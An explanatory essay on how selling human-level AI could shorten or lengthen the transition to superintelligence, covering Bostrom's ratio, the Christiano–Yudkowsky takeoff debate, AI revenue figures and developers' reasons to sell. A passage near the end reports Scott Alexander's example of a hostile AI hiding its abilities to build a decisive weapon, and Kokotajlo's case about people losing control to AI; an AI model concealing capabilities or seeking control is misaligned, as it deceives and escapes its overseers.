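# Commercial use of human-level AI before superintelligence: profit, resources and the length of the transition

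## What the period between human-level AI and superintelligence is

Human-level AI can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, and the transition period is the time it takes. During that time, developers (the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) may use their systems commercially, either by selling access to them or by using them to earn money in their own businesses. Large sales could shorten the transition period, because revenue pays for the chips, electricity and staff needed to build better AI, or lengthen it, because chips used to serve customers can't be used for research at the same time.

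The idea rests on five claims:

1. AI reaches roughly human level.
2. Developers can earn money by running it.
3. The earnings, and the prospect of more, draw resources toward AI.
4. Those resources change how fast AI improves.
5. The change in speed alters how long the transition period lasts and who holds power at its end.

Developers already earn money from AI that is worse than skilled people at much of their work. Human-level AI would have a larger market, since a system that can do most cognitive work can compete for most of the wages employers pay for that work. Investors who expect large profits will pay for data centres years before the profits come, so capital could flow to AI even if a developer temporarily kept its best system to itself.

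The weakest step in the argument is from resources to speed, which holds only if a lack of money and chips is what limits progress. If researchers are short of good ideas, or if an experiment takes months whatever its budget, a richer developer improves its AI no faster than a poorer one, and the transition period stays the same length. The claim about power would still partly hold, because a company that owns a large share of the world's chips when superintelligence arrives has an advantage. Everything after the first claim also takes time. Customers need months to change how they work, and data centres take longer to build, so a takeoff of a few days would finish before sales could affect it.

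### Why human level is a zone and not a date

AI reaches the level of skilled people at some tasks before others. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was at first 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. In tests before release, Anthropic's newest models also solved two open problems in black hole physics, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

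Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025), at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built the Remote Labor Index to measure how much ordinary paid work AI can do from start to finish. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including 3D models, advertisements, floor plans and data reports. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the AI receives the client's brief and input files, and three reviewers compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. They decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

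The best AI's pass rate on real freelance projects rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% by July 2026. In the ranking of 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news report. The next two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21% each.

Part of that rise comes from a better test setup rather than better models. At the launch, the testers allowed each AI $30 per project. For the July round, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, they allowed $50, or $150 for the most expensive model. They also gave each AI up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised drafts until the first had fixed them. This matters little for judging commercial use, since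 a business that buys AI labour would pay for the better setup too.

The July results also rule out using the length of job AI can handle to judge how close it is to human level. On this index, AI's success rate did not fall as the time a professional needed went up. AI still could not transcribe music, which is quick work for someone trained to do it, but it produced in minutes digital art that takes a person hours.

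Even a score of 100% would leave much remote work untested. The index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork, and its designers left out projects that involve talking with the client or waiting months to see whether the work succeeded. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the index's tasks are also too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Brand and Burnham's employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since tested AI models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models earned 65% of the available marks on average. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* with six models, including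 the two strongest on Epoch's general index of capability, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

Data from AI developers also support this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI with forecasts based on benchmarks. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than those forecasts implied.

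Someone who judges AI by its mathematics can hold that the zone of human-level AI has begun, while someone who judges it by office work can deny that AI is near the end of that zone. People disagree in the same way about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that a model released in 2025 basically met that definition. Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, rejected the claim and called for clearer milestones. Two forecasters who agree on when superintelligence will arrive can differ by a year or more on the length of the transition period because they use different tasks to date its start.

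### Bostrom's ratio and the crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave takeoff its best-known treatment in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length: a slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. (Other writers define a slow takeoff by the growth of world output, which matters for whether AI will be widely sold.) Bostrom then explained the length with a ratio:

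rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to grow once AI neared human level, because success would attract interest and investment. He expected it to grow faster still once the system passed the crossover, the point after which its own work drives most of its improvement. He also thought recalcitrance was more likely to fall than rise, for instance because a project could buy more hardware, and concluded that a moderate or fast takeoff was likely.

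A hypothetical example shows how money affects this ratio. Suppose people and capital outside the system supply 100 units of effort a year, and each point of capability takes 20 units. Capability then rises by 5 points a year at first. Suppose also that the AI adds 2 units of effort a year for every point gained. After gaining 50 points, it supplies 100 units a year, as much as the outsiders do. This is the crossover, which comes after about 7 years, when the pace has doubled to 10 points a year.

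If sales to customers double the outside effort to 200 units, capability reaches 50 points after about 4 years instead of 7. The extra money makes the AI more capable at every date, but the crossover, after which the AI does most of the work on itself, still comes after 7 years. The AI now has twice as much outside effort to match, so it must reach 100 points before it crosses over. If recalcitrance also doubles, from 20 units a point to 40, the richer project needs about 8 years to reach 50 points, compared with 7 for the poorer one.

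These calculations assume that recalcitrance stays constant along each path and that effort from people and from AI simply adds up. Neither assumption need hold in real research. In 2014 the organiser of an online reading group on Bostrom's book used renewable energy as a case to check whether progress follows a jump in funding. Public research funding rose steeply in the early 1980s, after the oil crisis, but measures of the technologies' performance continued along nearly straight lines. This is only one field, and solar cell research does not use computing power as AI research does, but the case is a reason to be careful about inferring progress from funding.

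The same organiser asked what a crossover would look like in an ordinary company. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its work time and make its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. AI now speeds up its makers' work far more than that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the gain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derived from this a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone. On the simple additive view, AI would then supply about two-fifths of the effective effort (0.7 of 1.7), and the crossover would come when the speed-up reached 2. METR's range is wide enough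 that Anthropic could be on either side of that point.

Commercial use complicates the definition of the crossover, because if only research counts as the system's own work, a developer could sell AI for years without moving closer to crossing over. The reading group's organiser suggested that a project has crossed over when its inputs are mostly its own outputs. Under that definition, revenue from customers counts, because the AI's paid work pays for the chips used to train its successor. A developer that funded itself from sales would be nearer the crossover than one that relied on investors' money, even if their models did equal amounts of research.

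One participant in the group doubted that earning power mattered much, arguing that an AI that could make money would transform a project run by a handful of people in a basement but add little to one with the Manhattan Project's budget. Others argued that projects would probably use up the easy ways to improve, such as buying more hardware, before AI reached human level, since doing so doesn't require human-level AI.

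Events have partly supported this objection. The leading developers resemble the Manhattan Project more than a small team in a basement, and investors have already advanced large sums against future earnings, which spreads the jump in resources that Bostrom expected near human level over several years. But the objection depends on comparing the AI's earnings with the project's starting budget, and even a budget that is enormous for a research project is small beside the wages of the world's office workers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates that the leading AI companies together earned about $20 billion a year in late 2025, a figure growing about fourfold annually. It notes that the trend would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031 if it continued, but also that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had levelled off. Even without a sudden leap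 in resources, earning power matters if it keeps a large project growing after investors would otherwise have stopped funding it.

### Two milestones that mark out the period

Human-level AI covers a range of capabilities, so forecasters have tried to define points within it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, uses two that come up throughout the debate.

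The first milestone is the Automated Coder, originally defined as an AI that can take over all of a developer's coding work and replace its entire coding staff. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has a more practical test, which is met when the developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This test is easier to pass because a company might prefer AI without engineers to engineers without AI, yet still do better with both. The milestone can therefore arrive while people are still writing and checking code.

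Top-expert-dominating AI, the later milestone, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system would be beyond human-level AI but not yet superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it. Under that definition, the gap between the AI and the best people must be twice the gap between the best people and the median professional. If the median professional in some field scored 50 on a test and the best scored 80, top-expert-dominating AI would need 80 and superintelligence 140.

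In the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, AI takes over what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. An Automated Coder writes the code for an experiment quickly, but someone still has to decide which experiments to run on the available chips. In some of the project's simulations, fully automated research leads to superintelligence within months. In others, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI's taste improves, so self-improvement stalls and the developer needs more computing power to go further. Commercial revenue would matter most in these runs.

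Published estimates do not always cover the same period. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, which the AI Futures Project estimates would take a year and a half at full speed. The transition period defined here continues until superintelligence, so it would last longer.

### Training, experiments and inference

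Developers turn money into better AI mainly through compute, which means chips and the data centres and electricity needed to run them. Compute has three technical uses. Training builds a final model by adjusting it on large amounts of data. Experiments test research ideas, usually on smaller models, to find which methods to use in the next full training run. Inference runs a finished model.

Inference includes serving customers and a developer's internal use of its own model, such as running copies to write code or plan experiments. As AI takes over more of the research, this internal use can claim a growing share of the chips. Gan classifies compute by purpose rather than by whether it is used for inference. The three purposes are service to customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. In Gan's scenario, half of the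 compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers.

All these purposes compete for the same chips. A developer can often use a chip to serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night. The chips are not fully interchangeable, though, because some suit inference better than training. A large training run also needs many thousands of chips joined by fast links, whereas a developer can spread the copies that serve customers across smaller data centres.

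Extra chips also bring less than proportional gains. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed. Gan assumed the square root for a scenario and did not estimate it from data. A different exponent would change how much customer income speeds up research.

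## Whether AI will be widely sold before superintelligence

Customers and researchers compete for a developer's chips only if the developer has something to sell during the transition period. The dispute is over whether systems stronger than those on sale today will also be widely sold before superintelligence arrives.

The dispute predates current AI products. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless people first learn to control it. Hanson thought AI would change the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did. Yudkowsky expected a jump lasting between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one started counting. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes how Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took up Hanson's side and gave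 it a testable form.

### Christiano's argument and his two tests

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that someone will build a slightly weaker AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one, because a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make. He also assumes that the weaker AI would be almost as useful, in the economy and in war, and that people would use it wherever it was worthwhile. Extremely powerful AI would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. He gives the example of an AI that could produce economic growth of 50% a year, which would come some years before one that could produce 100%.

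The profit motive links these steps. Suppose a group could raise $100 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform the world, because they could have made enormous profits in those six months. If developers and investors spot such opportunities, they sell AI at each level of capability before the next level exists.

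Christiano called this a slow takeoff, although he expects AI to change the world sooner than his opponents do. Yudkowsky objected that people who hold this view usually also expect superintelligence later, so the change comes sooner only relative to superintelligence.

Christiano also proposed a test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output now grows just under 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. By the same rule, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. AI Impacts, a research group, stated the rule for periods of any length (a doubling in n years should follow a completed doubling in 4n years or fewer) and compared it with estimates of past world output. Christiano meant the threshold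 to be faster than historical precedent, and in 2018 he gave a 30% chance that AI would cross it.

Economic output is an imprecise measure because it changes late and combines AI with everything else. Christiano later proposed tracking the revenue of general AI systems in the years before explosive growth, which he defined as world output doubling every year. That revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars a year if takeoff is slow, but stop somewhere between $10 million (the earnings of a few people in a basement) and about $10 trillion if it is fast. In a reply to the essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he added that if revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff counted as slow or fast would depend heavily on how investors valued AI's future.

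Revenue can understate the value of AI. A developer that uses AI in its own business records no sale, so Christiano thought the cost of AI might be a more reliable measure. Yudkowsky pointed out that competing sellers can earn much less than the value their customers gain.

### Thresholds, chimpanzees and a new kind of AI

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly weaker system always comes first, but he denies that it must have nearly the same effect. One of his main examples, in his reply to Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), is the first nuclear reactor. Splitting an atom releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. At a factor of 0.999, a burst of neutrons shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold.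 An hour before the reactor first sustained a reaction, it was almost identical but produced next to no power.

On this analogy, an AI soon stalls if each improvement leads to slightly less than one more, while a slightly better AI keeps improving. The weaker AI would never have earned much.

Christiano answered that AI which is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI which is great at it. At some point people and AI together will make progress twice as fast as people alone would. The next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three. He asked why AI should overtake human researchers only once it can double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than when it matches their pace and doublings still take about a year.

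Alexander sided mostly with Christiano. He argued that AI research has no counterpart to the neutrons that a reactor loses, so any system that can reliably improve itself is already past the threshold, though its progress may be slow. He also thought an AI could probably do two-thirds of the work of research without being able to do all of it, because interns already do much of the work in some laboratories and leave the hardest problems to a professor. The evidence since then supports Christiano on this point. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. This is the intermediate stage that Yudkowsky thought might last an hour or a month, and Anthropic was selling its AI throughout.

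Yudkowsky's other main example is the human brain. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of humans' effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for making technology or doing science, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. AI developers do select for usefulness, he argued, so they would find such improvements early. Alexander compares chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because its managers had neglected something obvious.

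Yudkowsky conceded that developers optimise for usefulness. But he argued that because a small change to a brain suited to a chimpanzee's life produced abilities as varied as farming and nuclear physics, designs exist in which a small step brings many abilities at once. Nobody knows whether or when AI research will find such a step. Alexander used the human precedent to estimate the timing. The 7 million years that separate chimpanzees from people are 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, too short for a four-year doubling of world output. Taken literally, the precedent would leave developers about a year to sell AI of intermediate ability, but Alexander called the comparison very forced.

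In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects that large language models, the kind of AI that developers sell today, will never become superintelligent. He argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody yet understands, and that someone will eventually find it or something like it. He guesses that training a human-level AI with such an algorithm would take a single consumer graphics card, where developers now use data centres. He thinks it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to get this AI from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, compared with the millions in the *AI 2027* scenario. Thirty researchers could do 30 person-years of work in one year, without revenue from customers. Byrnes therefore expects that nobody will put the new AI to use, even inside the company that builds it, before it is able to take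 over.

If Byrnes is right, developers might earn trillions of dollars from language models, and this would have no bearing on the transition period. One serious objection is that profitable ideas rarely go undiscovered for long when companies spend billions looking for them. Byrnes concedes this but names exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, unproved despite a $1 million prize, might turn out to have a simple solution that everyone has missed.

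That example now counts partly against Byrnes's argument, because Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude, a language model. Byrnes had expected language models to help find the new kind of AI only as ordinary software tools do, but a system that can contribute that much to a proof may contribute more to the search. Companies that already sell AI and own data centres would then be best placed to make the discovery. Byrnes had responded to this point too, saying that he cares mainly about what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

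The other objection came from a researcher who replied to Byrnes that the new kind of AI would at first work badly and run at enormous scale. In this researcher's view, someone with a large cluster would use the same methods to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The researcher gave a 3% chance to the strict version of the scenario, in which a small team with few chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks. The disagreement depends on whether language models stop improving before they can do all the work of research, which sales figures cannot settle.

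### Regulators, customers and the time adoption takes

Even if a slightly weaker AI is nearly as capable, people may not be allowed to use it. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until AI ended the world, and much of his case rested on regulation and bureaucracy. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day but then spent years getting permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would change little. Governments already restrict house-building and immigration, and he expected them to restrict AI that built houses too, and flawless machine translation to leave most barriers to trade and hiring abroad in place. He suggested that the company whose AI ends the world might be able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved it.

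In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano replied that regulators in at least some places allow companies to make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and the contents of data centres. He thought some governments would refuse to build, but that it was improbable all of them would. He also argued that AI could have large effects without many companies adopting it. Google alone was already about 1% of the US economy, and he imagined Google and its peers growing to 10–20%.

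Yudkowsky made an exception for lightly regulated products. He wrote that if he had to bet on some kind of AI making a sudden jump in income, he would choose either OpenAI's coding assistant Codex or AI companions. He thought AI companions might become a hundred-billion-dollar industry. So the objection from regulation is compatible with large sales, but it implies that they will be concentrated in software and entertainment, and that little of the benefit will appear in medicine, housing or transport before superintelligence.

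An AI might also hide its abilities. In Alexander's example, an AI hostile to people has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to seem less able than it is for a year, during which the economy grows more slowly than the AI's true ability would allow. This could reduce sales of the best systems, but a commercial developer would lose customers to any competitor whose AI did the work, unless rival developers' systems held back as well.

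Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in 2024 that the time needed to fit AI into a business could by itself delay wide sales. Companies have to connect it to their data, rewrite procedures and check the results. If this takes a company 18 months and developers release a much better model every six months, three better models will have appeared by the time it finishes, and the one it prepared for will have earned little. Sales would then jump once a model could take over a remote worker's job with hardly any preparation.

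*The Economics of Growth*, by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, describes how general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer needed costly reorganisation and could lower output for a time before raising it. Christiano replied to arguments from delay that weak AI is slow to adopt, powerful AI will be quick to adopt, and AI in between will take an intermediate time. On that view, companies would adopt each new model somewhat faster than the one before, and sales would rise steeply but not in a single jump.

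In Aschenbrenner's account, AI still sells widely before superintelligence, but the sales come toward the end of the period. A developer might therefore have very high income for months, rather than the years Christiano would expect.

### An AI sector growing inside a slow economy

AI could sell widely for a while without any visible effect on world output, and some critics of Christiano think output is the wrong thing to watch. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, has argued that the important date is the point of no return, after which people can no longer regain control over AI. Loss of control and faster growth would result from different AI abilities, and the delay between ability and effect would also differ. An AI seeking control only has to neutralise its opponents, whereas faster growth depends on firms and households around the world changing what they do. Kokotajlo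 thinks people could lose control first, possibly years before growth speeds up.

Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Christiano was not convinced, saying that companies can turn AI into products much faster than they could with earlier technologies, so AI could speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better version exists. Kokotajlo calls the analogy far from perfect. It is also compatible with AI being widely sold before superintelligence, since European trading companies made large profits overseas long before 1850.

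*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that if AI output grows much faster than the rest of the economy, it stays too small to notice until shortly before it exceeds everything else. Christiano's reply worked through the simplest case, in which AI does the same work as people and total output is the sum of the two.

Let the rest of the economy produce 100 units every year, and let AI output multiply by g each year. If AI currently produces A units, the whole economy doubles over the next year when

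100 + gA = 2 × (100 + A), which gives A = 100 / (g − 2).

If AI output triples each year while the rest of the economy produces a steady 100 units, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI also produces 100. Four years earlier, AI produced about 1.2 units, so total output grew from about 101 to 200 over those four years, just short of a doubling.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of the whole economy in the four years before | Slow takeoff by Christiano's test? |
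|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200 | 2.85-fold | Yes |
| 3 | 100 | 1.98-fold | Borderline |
| 4 | 50 | 1.50-fold | No |

If the rest of the economy also grows by 3% a year, the middle case passes comfortably (about 2.2-fold) and the last still fails (about 1.7-fold). Growth of around three times a year is therefore the boundary between slow and fast takeoff on Christiano's test.

Failing the test doesn't rule out very large sales. In the last row, AI output is still 3% of the rest of the economy two years before the one-year doubling begins, or about $3 trillion a year in a world economy of about $100 trillion.

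Christiano thought takeoff would be slower than in this model for several reasons. The most important is that people and AI complement each other, so they produce more together than they would separately. AI that can handle only short tasks makes the people around it more productive, so growth rises earlier. He gave about a 30% chance that this effect, from AI being limited to short tasks, would be enough on its own for a clearly slow takeoff. He also thought a shortage of computers and other capital would hold AI back.

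Developers might instead use AI mostly for AI research. If they devoted half of its labor to research, progress would speed up once AI did the work of millions of people, well before it did the work of billions. After weighing these arguments, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as defined by his own test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Most of that probability was for cases close to the test's boundary, and he gave less than 10% to the kind of sudden leap that Yudkowsky describes.

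His test also doesn't show what came before superintelligence. If regulators and slow customers delay the effects of superintelligence, world output could take four years to double and then one year to double again, all after superintelligence exists. The takeoff would then count as slow even if nobody had sold human-level AI beforehand. Revenue avoids some of this problem because it is recorded as sales happen.

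### Revenue and productivity up to late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic publish or leak their run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the two companies' combined figure tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late August. Anthropic accounted for most of the rise in 2026, growing from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July. Its figure was about $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion a month later, according to the business news outlet NDTV Profit, which cited the company's disclosures before its planned share offering. About 250 of its customers had each brought in at least $10 million over the previous twelve months.

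These figures contradict any version of the fast view on which AI earns almost nothing before superintelligence. Christiano suggested a way to measure how much they should change people's minds. Suppose someone who believes in fast takeoff thinks revenue is equally likely to stop within each factor of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. That range contains six factors of ten, and $100 billion is past four of them. Reaching $100 billion therefore had a one in three chance if takeoff is fast and was close to certain if it is slow. Someone who started at even odds should now think slow takeoff three times as likely as fast.

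Byrnes rejected the procedure when revenue was still around $1 billion. He said his belief in fast takeoff implies nothing about sales of language models, just as the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. He also thought the first billion should have surprised nobody, since the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year and software could obviously take some of that. Christiano replied that anyone who expects sales to level off before AI transforms the economy should say at what level, and asked what would stop AI that can earn $1 trillion a year from earning $10 trillion.

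Byrnes's objection is logically sound, but he also expected language models to level off while they mainly assisted skilled people. A hundredfold rise in revenue is some evidence against that expectation, though it doesn't refute it. The rise is not evidence against his claim that little research separates a new kind of AI from superintelligence.

The pattern of revenue growth fits Yudkowsky's view better than the total does. In 2021 Christiano guessed that Codex's revenue would quickly grow to less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Starting from $10 million in 2021, that would have meant $320 million in 2026. Yudkowsky had named coding as a likely place for a jump. You and Bye suggest that revenue growth accelerated in 2026 because coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, much as ChatGPT had multiplied OpenAI's revenue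 more than tenfold in 2023. But revenue jumped because developers sold a better system while it was still well short of human level, which is close to what Christiano's profit argument predicts. Coding also needs no licence and little integration work, so its growth is weak evidence of how fast a hospital or a bank would adopt the same model.

Combined growth of three to four times a year is close to the boundary in Christiano's simple model, and the latest figures do not show which side of it the industry is on. Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. From the end of July to the end of October, it grew from $65 billion to $81 billion, a pace of about 2.4 times a year. Three months at one company is thin evidence, and the $65 billion figure came from press reports while the $81 billion figure came from the company. If the slowdown lasted, AI would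 spend longer as a large but not dominant part of the economy, and a slow takeoff by Christiano's test would become more likely.

Revenue of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world economy, so at a tenfold rise every two years it would equal today's entire world output after six years. You and Bye conclude that within six years either growth slows or AI reshapes the economy; they do not forecast that revenue will rise that far. Which happens depends partly on whether revenue has been rising because AI keeps getting better or because firms and households are still adopting what AI could already do. Adoption slows after a few years, but progress could keep opening new markets, such as office work in general, and each would start its own round of adoption.

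AI sales have barely shown up in productivity statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Yudkowsky expected economic statistics to stay on trend until the end, and so far they have. Christiano's view is also consistent with this result, because AI sales are still small. If customers gained $3 of output for every dollar they paid (an invented ratio), $105 billion of sales would add about $315 billion, or 0.3% of world output. Even if all of that gain went to the United States, which produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, it would be a little over 1% of American output. A much larger gain should have been visible, so the productivity figure counts against claims that AI is already transforming most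 work.

Anyone who expects superintelligence, and explosive growth soon after it, by 2029 should expect both of Christiano's tests to fail, unless AI revenue starts growing faster. A four-year doubling of world output that began in December 2026 could not finish before the end of 2030. If AI revenue kept growing three- to fourfold a year, it would reach $10 trillion between the end of 2029 and the autumn of 2030.

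AI could still be widely sold in that case. At fourfold growth, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would be earning about $1.7 trillion a year by August 2028. You and Bye estimate that if the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by the summer of 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if capabilities stop improving then.

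## Why a developer would sell its AI or keep it

A developer with a human-level system could do four things with it:

1. Sell access, so that customers put the AI to work in their own businesses.
2. Run businesses of its own, with the AI as the workforce.
3. Use the AI only for research on better AI.
4. Hold the system back from any large-scale use.

A large developer can combine these options, using different ones for different models or at different times. Its choices determine whether outsiders can use its best system during the transition period.

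### What each use earns and costs

A developer that sells access can earn money from industries it knows nothing about. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and in the year to September more than 11,900 customers each brought it at least $100,000, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But the seller earns only the price, and customers keep any value above it. Middlemen also take part of the price. In 2025 Anthropic made 47% of its sales through the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google, which are also its investors, suppliers and rivals. It paid them about 16 cents per dollar of those sales, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

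A developer that runs its own business earns the value of the finished product instead of the price of the labour behind it. It must also supply whatever the AI can't, such as laboratories, licences and buyers' trust. Alphabet, Google's parent company, does this in medicine through Isomorphic Labs, which after years of work has postponed its goal of getting a drug into human trials to the end of 2026. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that Anthropic has set up a biology laboratory near San Francisco and plans early-stage drug work in areas that ordinary companies find unprofitable. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes its first programmes, which include rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

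A developer that uses its chips for research on better AI gives up the sales it could have made with them in return for a better next model. No leading developer uses its AI only for research, though staff often work with a new model for some time before customers can. Research is still central to Anthropic's strategy. In October 2026, the company published its prospectus, the document that investors read before a company first sells shares to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

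A developer's motives for holding a system back are mostly indirect. It may fear lawsuits, theft of the model or serious harm to the public, or a government may force a delay. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Anthropic's legal form gives it some freedom to delay. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its founders will also control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors could not easily force it to sell a system. However, Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to rivals without them.

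### The case for selling

In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Anthropic's chief executive explained why no developer turns customers away to put every chip into training. Without revenue, Amodei said, a developer couldn't raise money or sign deals for the next year's compute. A developer that only served customers would fall behind and lose them, so each company divides its compute between training and customers. Amodei used an even split as a round figure.

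Investors seem to reward sales. When Anthropic announced a $30 billion fundraising round in February 2026, it said its run-rate revenue had reached $14 billion after growing tenfold in each of the past three years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

But a developer that has already raised the money could go without sales for a while. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June 2026, as Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. It had spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the previous six months, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. If that spending kept growing at the same pace and Anthropic sold nothing, the cash would last until about the start of 2028, or less long after salaries and other costs. So the need for revenue gives a developer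 a strong reason to sell if it expects the transition to last several years, but a weak one if it expects superintelligence within a year. The need also matters less to Google, which can pay for AI out of its advertising business.

Competition gives a developer a more immediate reason to sell. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Amodei has said that Anthropic would lose to its rivals and go out of business if it stayed out of the contest. Its customers switch models quickly. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), a newsletter analysis of the prospectus. Many customers have no long-term contract, and Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. A developer that stopped releasing models for half a year would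 put most of its income at risk.

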